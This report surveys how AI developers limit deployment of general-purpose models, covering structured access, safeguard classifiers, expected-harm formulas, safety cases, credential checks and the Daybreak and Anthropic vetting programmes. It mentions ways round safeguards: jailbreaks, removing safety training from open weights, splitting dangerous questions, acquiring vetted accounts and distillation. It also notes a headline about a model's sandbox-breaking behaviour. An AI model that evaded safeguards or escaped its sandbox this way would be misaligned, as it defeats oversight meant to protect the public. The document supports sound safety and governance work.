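# Limits on the deployment of general-purpose AI: who may use a model, how much, where and under what monitoring

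## What deployment limits are and why developers set them

A deployment limit is a developer's restriction on who may use an AI model after its release, how much, from where, by which route or for how long. This section concerns general-purpose models, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines as those that "can perform a broad range of distinct tasks". They include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their breadth makes limits hard to draw, because a model that can find and repair flaws in a company's own software can also find flaws in someone else's. People in the field call such an ability dual-use.

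### Why hosting gives the developer control

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. When a developer hosts a model, that file stays on computers the developer owns or rents, and users never get a copy. A user types a request into an app, or writes a program that sends it through an API (an interface by which one program calls another). The developer's machines run the model on the request and send back the answer. Because every request passes through those machines and is usually tied to an account, the developer can refuse it, slow it down, monitor it for signs of misuse, or close the account.

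This power ends once people can download the weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without logging in, and nobody else sees what they ask. They can train it further on their own examples until it no longer refuses anything. They can also pass the file on, and the developer cannot recall it. A licence may forbid all of this, but the developer has to identify violators before it can enforce the terms.

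### The five settings of a limit

A deployment limit has up to five settings, which a developer can adjust separately.

- Population is who may use the model. Only vetted organisations may use Claude Mythos 5.2, the strongest cybersecurity and biology model of the developer Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page.
- Volume is how much they may use it. Goel, in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, reported that subscribers on Claude's Pro plan can spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5.2, the version of the same model that Anthropic sells to the general public.
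- Place is where they may use it from. Google offers its Gemini 4 Carbon model inside Search only in certain countries, as Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, noted.
- Channel is the route by which they reach it. Business customers who have not passed Anthropic's vetting can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
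- Duration is how long the restriction lasts. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, to a small group of testers, trusted partners and government users for two weeks and then opened it to paying customers, an episode that Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* recounts.

In practice, developers combine these limits. To select Carbon in Search, a person must be at least 18, live in a supported country, and have a personal Google account and a top-tier subscription, and their use is still capped daily. A strict limit of one kind can also make up for a loose limit of another. Claude Security is probably open to unvetted businesses because users can do far less with a code scanner than with a blank text box, which partly replaces vetting.

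### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the theory behind these arrangements when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the main example. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model without giving them the model itself. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He also points to laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen each order and send customers the DNA without giving them the printer.

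Structured access requires the developer to prevent harm, whether or not the user intends it, by restricting how people use the system. The developer must also stop users from getting around those restrictions by modifying the system, reverse engineering it or building a copy.

Shevlane divides restrictions on use into software controls, which are built into the software, and procedural controls, which apply to the steps a person goes through to get access to it. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, which is a blunt software control, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses.

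The second requirement protects the first. If a developer carefully trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but then publishes the weights and training code, anyone can retrain the model to undo the refusals. Vetting users also fails, because a person the developer turned away can get a copy from someone else.

Shevlane thinks a developer can rarely publish most of a model and hold back only the dangerous part. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This made the model useless to anyone who lacked that code, but fully usable by anyone who found a substitute online. He argues that, for know-how of this kind, no amount of information lets a person achieve only the good ends.

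His preference for cloud services over local copies rests on several practical advantages:

- A hosted service can tell uses apart by rule. OpenAI sorted applications of GPT-3 into those it generally allowed (pulling keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could enforce the rules because it could see the traffic.
- A hosted service can tell users apart, since people must log in, and can give them different levels of access or different quotas.
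- The developer can change its mind, tightening a rule or withdrawing an ability that turns out to be dangerous.
- The user has no local copy to tamper with.

The ability to change course matters most, because developers are poor at forecasting what people will do with a new model and cannot undo an open release if they guess wrong. Shevlane lists ways to protect a local copy, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. He calls this approach an uphill struggle and thinks it is needed mainly where a network connection is unreliable, as in self-driving cars.

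This argument rests on how software works and a handful of examples, not on measurements of how much harm structured access prevents. Two gaps in structured access have grown since 2022. One is that hosting does not fully meet the second requirement, because outsiders can train a new model on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. Shevlane foresaw this and proposed quotas against it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic now claims that illicit distillation happens at industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. The other gap is that structured access governs only one developer's model. If a rival publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, an attacker can use that instead.

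Another objection is political, that the scheme concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane considers this and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that open release lets each person use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. Company control is therefore avoidable, but the objection still has force because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their own vetting programmes in 2026.

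### Limits on access and limits on behaviour

A limit on access depends on who is asking or by what route, while a limit on behaviour depends on what they ask for. Developers build behavioural limits mainly by training the model to decline certain requests or by putting a separate filter, called a safeguard classifier, around it.

A classifier is an automated system, smaller than the model itself, that screens the model's traffic. Developers usually label many requests and answers as harmful or harmless, then train the classifier on them to score how likely new text is to be harmful. In use, the classifier scores the request, the model's answer, or both. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends it elsewhere. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless use.

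Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Claude Fable works this way. Its classifiers block tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research, and an older, weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and indicated to Help Net Security's readers that protection was no weaker. If both claims hold, much of what Fable 5.1 blocked was harmless. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that Anthropic ran a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours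 for the first version, Fable 5, and that nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that defeats all the safeguards. This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not show how many narrower tricks worked.

Developers combine the two kinds of limit because the text of a request often does not show whether it is dangerous. A defender checking whether an intruder could break into her employer's network may type the same words as the intruder, so no classifier can separate them on wording alone. Checking her identity and employer gives the developer the missing information, and it can then relax the behavioural limits for her while keeping them in place for everyone else.

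Figures from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) show how the layers stack. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving approved defenders access to stronger cyber tools. OpenAI put a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits and bypassing log-ins, to several models and counted how often each complied:

| Model and access | Screening around the model | Share of requests completed |
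|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, approved defenders (Daybreak Blue) | Off | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, approved specialists (Daybreak Red) | Not specified for this test | 95.0% |

Permission to use a model does little for tasks that the model refuses. In OpenAI's own test, which covers only the most sensitive requests, approval and the removal of the outer screening barely changed the result, because the model was still trained to refuse. The large increase came with a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. For everyday defensive work, the company says removing the screening does help.

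Limits on what a model can be used for can also replace limits on who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a small group of partners. In June it released Fable 5 to the public alongside Mythos 5, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, describes the two as identical apart from Fable's safeguards. Fable's classifiers made it possible to offer the model to more people. Classifiers also depend on hosting, since a person who downloads a model can leave them out.

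### What the limits are for

Developers most often say they limit deployment to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* cites wide-reaching cyberattacks and bioweapons as the reasons for that model's safeguards. A related aim is to give defenders a head start. OpenAI says defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale, and it wants defenders to have the strongest tools first. Google gave a more modest reason for initially restricting Carbon. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that the company wanted to gather feedback and improve the guardrails.

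Developers also limit deployment for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Each answer takes computing time, so a cap on volume can share out scarce capacity. A cap can also steer heavy users towards more expensive plans. Outsiders can't tell from the cap alone which reason lies behind it, and Goel gives none for the limit on Fable. The law can impose a limit that the developer did not choose. For example, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved. Limits also protect the developer's business, and Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 had a partly commercial motive. Measures against distillation serve both safety and commerce, because a copy of the model would lack its safeguards and compete with it.

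A limit's stated purpose is weak evidence of its effect. Safeguards aimed at attackers also affect defenders, many of whom faced high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can remove the guardrails from a model with downloadable weights. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports this complaint second-hand and without numbers, but the 2.0% completion rate in OpenAI's August test makes it easy to believe.

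The history of Mythos is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months. The safeguards may have improved that fast, or the first restriction may have been tighter than necessary, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

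### Where practice stands in late 2026

By November 2026 the three developers had settled on roughly the same pattern. They opened a general model to most users, or at least most paying ones, and reserved stronger cyber or biology abilities for vetted organisations. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 widely and restricts Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes GPT‑6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level of cyber ability at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI still released Astra broadly, with strengthened protections. It gave the more specialised GPT‑6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests must by default come from approved networks. Google opened Carbon to developers,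 businesses and top-tier subscribers on 10 November, about two weeks after first releasing it to selected defenders. For organisations that want its cyber tools, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires background checks, limits use to internal security teams and forbids sharing or reselling access.

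## Working out which limits a model needs

Background checks, usage caps and approved networks all burden legitimate users, so a developer needs a reason for picking one over another. Company policies mostly offer a rule of thumb, which is to apply the measures attached to a capability threshold once tests show that a model has crossed it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company may admit only verified users when a model crosses a lower threshold and may withhold the model from the public when it crosses a higher one, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

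Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this procedure never measures risk. A developer can know that its model writes good exploits without knowing how much harm a given restriction prevents. They propose tracing the path from the capability to the damage and quantifying it, as the nuclear industry does. A developer can do a rough version of this in five steps.

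### From a feared harm to a setting

The developer starts by naming the harm and who would cause it. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, so Murray and colleagues define each scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. They grade attackers on a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. In one scenario, a mid-level criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in a public-facing application, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The type of attacker affects the choice of limit, because an identity check that deters a hobbyist may barely hinder a state agency that can set up a front company.

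The developer next has to work out what the model adds to the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. The answer can change after release. OpenAI concedes in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that a rival could release an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and that this would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls "fall apart" once models become widely available. That is right if the freely available model is as good as the restricted one, but if it is weaker, the restriction still denies attackers some capability, and the developer has to estimate how much.

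The third step is to find the point in the attack where access to the model matters. Murray and colleagues use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out. They treat an attack as succeeding only if every included step succeeds, so they multiply the steps' chances together. In an invented example, an attack with four steps whose chances are 50%, 20%, 50% and 20% has a 1% chance overall. If the model's help with writing an exploit had raised the second step from 10% to 20%, withholding that help would cut the overall chance to 0.5%, not to zero, because the attackers sometimes manage the step unaided.

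The developer can then choose a limit that acts on that step. In this case, it could reserve exploit-writing for vetted users and leave the rest of the model open. For mass phishing, where the harm depends on scale, a cap on volume might work better. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests comparing limits experimentally by varying an AI agent's rate limit, the amount of text it can take in, its tools and its command-line access to see which changes most affect its performance on cyber tasks.

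Finally, the developer estimates how many legitimate users would lose access under a limit, how long others would wait and what they would have done with the model. The legitimate users most affected by a limit on exploit-writing are defenders who write exploits to test their own systems.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula ties these steps together:

**Expected harm per year = misusers with access × attempts each before cut-off × chance of success per attempt × damage per success**

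All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose 100 people with access want to misuse a model. Each makes 10 attempts a year before the developer closes the account, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. That is 1,000 attempts, 10 successes and $10 million of expected harm a year. If vetting removes 90% of the misusers, 10 remain and the figure falls to $1 million. Other limits act on other factors:

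| Limit | Factor it lowers | Invented change | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $10 million |
| Vetting | Misusers with access | 100 to 10 | $1 million |
| A volume cap, or monitoring that closes accounts sooner | Attempts each | 10 to 2 | $2 million |
| Withholding help with one step of the attack | Chance of success | 1% to 0.5% | $5 million |
| Giving defenders access first, so that they can prepare | Damage per success | $1 million to $500,000 | $5 million |

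The formula leaves out the honest applicants whom vetting wrongly rejects, and the second factor depends on how quickly the developer detects misuse.

The $1 million figure for vetting is also too low, because it covers only the people who still have access. The other 90 can go on attacking without the model. If their chance of success drops to 0.5%, as in the four-step example, and they still make 10 attempts each, they cause $4.5 million of harm a year, which brings the total to $5.5 million. Vetting has therefore prevented $4.5 million of harm, or 90% of the $5 million that the model added. A developer that ignored the harm people can do without the model would claim that vetting had prevented $9 million.

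Murray and colleagues use the same four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimate that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of them, compared with a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attacks attract more police attention. If that is right, a volume cap limits a factor that AI raises relatively little, though a tight enough cap would still reduce harm.

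These results are tentative. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the part of several experts. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the model did, some more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

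They also leave out of their models the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access to the AI, which is the quantity that matters most for deployment limits. They assume that every attacker has full use of the AI, reasoning that determined people can still get around the safeguards of leading models, and suggest adding this probability later. Until someone estimates it, such models can show which harms are worth limiting but not how much a particular limit would reduce them.

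### Where the formula goes wrong

Some of the people excluded by vetting will buy or steal an approved account. If 30 of the 90 get back in, 40 misusers have access and the formula gives $4 million, four times the first estimate. Attackers also change their methods, so a risk model based on last year's attacks may describe this year's poorly. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, which now increasingly just steals it.

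Multiplying the factors assumes that changing one doesn't affect the others. Vetting probably breaks this assumption because it catches clumsy applicants more often than skilled ones. Suppose ten skilled people cause half of the original $10 million in harm and are the ten who pass. Vetting then removes 90% of the misusers, but those with access still cause $5 million of harm. Caps can have a similar effect, since someone who gets two attempts instead of ten will choose targets more carefully.

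Average damage can also hide a rare disaster. If 999 of every 1,000 successes cause $100,000 of damage each and the other causes about $900 million, the average is $1 million. With ten successes a year, the huge loss would come about once a century. In almost every other year, recorded damage would total $1 million, and the developer would conclude that its $10 million estimate had been far too high. Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles such rare, extreme losses poorly, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a coarser method for rare events with too little history for precise estimates. An assessor assigns the harm to one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands, then reads the level of risk from a grid.

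A single answer can be enough to cause some harms, for example if it contains the missing piece of a weapon design. A weekly usage cap won't prevent this, and banning the user afterwards is too late. The developer has to keep dangerous people from getting access in the first place, or stop the model from giving that answer.

Even a perfect estimate would not settle whether $1 million of expected harm a year is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues describe this as a moral judgement as well as a technical one. They argue, in the context of the EU's AI Act, that the developer's safety team or management should not make the moral part alone.

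### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to misuse and distinguishes two kinds of safety case. The developer first tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could not, the safety case rests on that inability, and the model needs no special limits. If it could, the developer adds safeguards and bases the safety case on tests in which a red team tries to defeat them. Because a real attacker may try harder than a red team, DeepMind's plan gives the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

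Access restrictions are one of those safeguards. DeepMind would limit a dangerous model to vetted groups of users and approved uses, which gives attackers fewer ways to probe it. The company might also restrict users who often trigger its monitoring. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

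*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that, with its safeguards in place, the model adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and daily fixes for any weaknesses discovered.

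The argument expresses all its measurements as time, so a limit on access counts as extra time that a misuser has to spend. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the path to the harm, and the red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each tester takes. It measures the effect of bans separately, because repeatedly closing testers' accounts would interrupt their search for other weaknesses. In the main test, it only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to beat the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

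The developer then converts time into risk:

**Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

*a* is the expected number of attempts, and *D* is the damage per success. *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how many people are willing to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across these people. This formula combines the misusers and attempts from the earlier one into a single number and makes the chance of success depend on time spent.

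Safeguards change *p(t)* by slowing novices down. A novice who sends *Q* harmful requests a day needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests without safeguards, and *r/Q + E(r)* days with them, where *E(r)* is the extra time spent getting around the safeguards. In an invented example, 100 requests at 10 a day take 10 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 20 days, a novice needs 30 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will have given up by then. The developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model, subtracts the risk that would exist with no model, and releases the model only if the difference is below its threshold.

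Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a trick that defeats every safeguard at once. Risk takes time to rise because novices still need to finish their attempts. With the example settings, risk crosses the threshold after three months. The imagined developer allows itself one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access, so it would act in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month allowance arbitrary, and the three months follow from settings they chose rather than from data.

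The model of risk rests on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

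Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can compensate with cautious estimates. The second assumption looks the weakest, since more people may well try an attack if a model makes it easier. A developer could assume a higher number of attempts, but the paper acknowledges that too much caution makes every model look dangerous.

The method suits slow harms that need many requests, and the researchers who proposed it concede that it is hard to apply when a few requests are enough. It also covers only novices, whereas eight of Murray and colleagues' nine cyber scenarios involve actors above the amateur level, including professional criminals and state agencies. A developer would need a separate argument for these actors.

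Developers should test how much a proposed access limit adds to the safeguards already in place, because vetting may add little if classifiers already stop the people it would exclude. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) applies this kind of test to biology assistants, measuring whether a safeguard added on top of the provider's own makes them safer. Two set-ups using Claude Opus appeared to separate harmful requests from harmless ones well, but closer accounting attributed this to the provider's safeguards in both. The added layer changed the result by −4.3 points in one set-up and not at all in the other.

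### Checking permission only when it matters

Most of what people do with a general-purpose model is harmless, so restricting the whole model to vetted users mainly blocks harmless use. A narrower option is to ask for credentials only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described such schemes as hypothetical. By 2026, OpenAI's Daybreak programme for approved defenders was close to being such a scheme.

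*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how a system could check users' credentials before giving them sensitive knowledge. Experts would sort that knowledge into categories and assign a credential to each. In biology, basic facts might require no credential, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, the system would identify the answer's category and check whether the user holds the right credential. If not, it can refuse and explain which credential is required. According to Wybitul, an identity check costs less than $2 per user.

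How a credential check affects legitimate users depends on what the model did before. If the developer asks for credentials only where the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some get an answer they would have been denied. A few misusers may also pass the check, so it has to be strict. Asking for credentials where the model used to answer freely leaves honest users worse off, but it also makes it harder to split a dangerous question into many innocent-looking ones, a trick that defeats systems that judge each question by its text.

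Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an Anthropic classifier system that wrongly refused about 0.5%. But a virologist would face the check far more often than the average user, so a developer should measure the burden on the affected profession as well as across all users. Wybitul also warns that some countries do not offer the necessary certificates and that linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. Nobody had tested the full system when he proposed it.

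### Tiers run by regulators

In all of these schemes the developer estimates the risk of a product that it wants to sell. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give the decision to regulators. Their proposal has three tiers:

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, anonymously, with downloadable weights |
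| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Users who meet registration, identity and usage rules that tighten as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full logging and no public download |

A public body, such as a national AI safety institute, would grade each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it is used in, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of the four grades would decide the tier, so a fairly modest model that can acquire resources or launch other agents could be placed in the top tier. Developers would supply evidence, and the regulator would audit it. Toh and Jain think grading by developers is fast but unverified, and thresholds written into law are authoritative but slow and coarse.

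Much of their argument concerns downloadable weights. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A regulator who tests the original model therefore learns little about the altered copies that people will use. They conclude from this that developers should never publish the weights of top-tier systems.

Toh and Jain also define the right breadth of access as the widest at which expected risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. This follows the same reasoning as the harm formula, except that a public body chooses the acceptable level. But they don't say how to calculate the risk, and the curves in their figures are illustrations. The definition also leaves out what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a regulator could restrict a model long after an equivalent had become free to download.

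The tiers are also coarse. A system's stated purpose cannot lower the tier set by its capability, so Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, would probably both belong in the top tier. The public would then lose access to Fable unless the regulator graded the safeguarded version as a less capable system.

Toh and Jain acknowledge other weaknesses in the scheme. It needs competent institutions and better tests than exist now, and it concentrates the strongest AI in fewer hands. Weights will sometimes leak, and developers in some countries will publish theirs anyway, so regulators would have to coordinate across borders.

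## Choosing who may use the model and checking that they qualify

Whether a company or a regulator grades the model, someone still has to decide which people may use it and check whether each applicant is one of them. The developer can draw the line in roughly five places:

- Everyone. The developer asks for little more than an email address and relies on the model's refusals and classifiers.
- Adults. It adds an age condition, as Google does for Gemini 4 Carbon in Search.
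- Identified users. It learns the person's legal name, so it can ban the person and not just the account.
- Vetted professionals. Applicants also have to show a job or a research purpose that calls for the restricted ability.
- Invited organisations. The developer picks the users itself. Anthropic began this way in April 2026, when it gave an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 companies through a scheme called Project Glasswing, which Anthropic later extended to about 150 more organisations.

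Each step down the list shuts out more misusers but also more honest users, and it burdens some honest users more than others. A large bank can probably produce an auditor's certificate in an afternoon, while someone who looks for flaws in open-source software in the evenings may have no evidence of their work other than the flaws they have found.

Age is the simplest of these conditions and the easiest to evade, because a child can type any birth date. In 2025, OpenAI's terms let people use ChatGPT from 13, with a parent's permission until 18. Anthropic required Claude users to be at least 18. Google accepted teenagers on Gemini from 13, and younger children through accounts their parents managed. A service that wants better evidence can estimate age from a selfie or from how someone uses the account, though this will misjudge some adults. It can instead ask for an identity document, which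 some adults don't have. The vetted programmes already check a document that gives a birth date, and OpenAI rejects individual applicants to Daybreak whose check shows they are under 18.

### One model in two versions

A developer can offer the same model to different groups of users under different safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, with strict classifiers for the general public and looser safeguards for vetted users.

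When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead. According to Help Net Security, this is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology. A vetted tester whom Anthropic has approved for that kind of work can send the same request to Mythos and get the stronger model's answer. The two versions cost the same, so who can use Mythos depends on vetting rather than price.

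Anthropic has loosened the restrictions on the public version over time. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes the first version, Fable 5, as having "conservative safety guardrails". Anthropic claimed 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1. It attributed part of the drop to a rule change that let users ask the model to find software flaws, though still not to write exploits for them. With Fable 5.2, blocks fell by about a further 55% overall, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Blocks can fall because the classifier is more accurate or because the rules are more permissive, and the total does not show how much each contributed here.

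Outside the restricted fields, the public seems to lose little. Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The company lists only Mythos's scores on its cybersecurity tests, so readers cannot tell how much the safeguards limit Fable in cybersecurity, where such limits matter most.

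A practical advantage of pairing is that Anthropic can probably move the boundary between the versions by adjusting the safeguards, without retraining the model. The weakness is that the public product contains all the dangerous abilities behind a filter, so someone who defeats the filter has in effect reached Mythos without any vetting.

OpenAI uses the same arrangement for GPT‑5.6 Sol, which approved defenders get without its outer screening. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber is a separate model that OpenAI made by training Sol further, so a trick that gets past Sol's safeguards does not give anyone access to it. The extra training did not help with everything. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and OpenAI attributes this to Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.

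### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for defenders grew out of the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. In June 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access: GPT‑5.5 with ordinary safeguards, GPT‑5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for specialists who attack systems with permission. In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for people who need more than ordinary access.

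Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to a break-in, sorting reported flaws by urgency and checking that a patch works. Red adds penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), red teaming (imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences) and writing exploits. The tier determines which models refuse less, as the rules that OpenAI had in force at the end of November 2026 show:

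| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
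| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires applicants to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and switch on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. The applicant registers a physical security key and then goes through an identity check. Daybreak is not available in every region, and completing every step does not guarantee approval.

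OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. An administrator submits a form describing the organisation, its security work and the accounts it will use. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI also reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability itself, and decides separately on access to Blue and Red. An organisation that gets Red must make its staff log in through its own single sign-on system. For GPT‑6 Cyber, it must by default also register the network addresses from which its programs will call the model.

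After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for chosen employees or a chosen software project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must then turn it on before making a request, so an approved engineer's routine work stays under the ordinary safeguards unless she chooses to use Daybreak.

Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into products for their customers. Security companies that want to do so can apply to a separate partner programme, which Axios reported includes Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Members also accept a policy against cyber abuse, which covers dual-use work that goes beyond their permission.

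Individuals can lose access if they switch off Advanced Account Security, no longer have a qualifying key on the account or let an eligible plan lapse. Fixing the problem does not restore access automatically. Members who lost access over account security must repeat the identity check, and OpenAI reviews their application again. OpenAI can also withdraw access for a breach of policy.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

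Until October 2026 Anthropic's programme for security professionals had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
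| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the restricted model of the pair, so it is no longer open only to organisations. An independent researcher on a paid plan can use it for defensive work. Every tier prohibits certain acts, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that nobody else can use it), election interference and the mass destruction of data.

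Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. Individuals who want Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their legal name, address and registration number. They must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and that they replace, at least every seven days, the keys that let programs access the model. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant log-ins and stop accepting long-lived keys.

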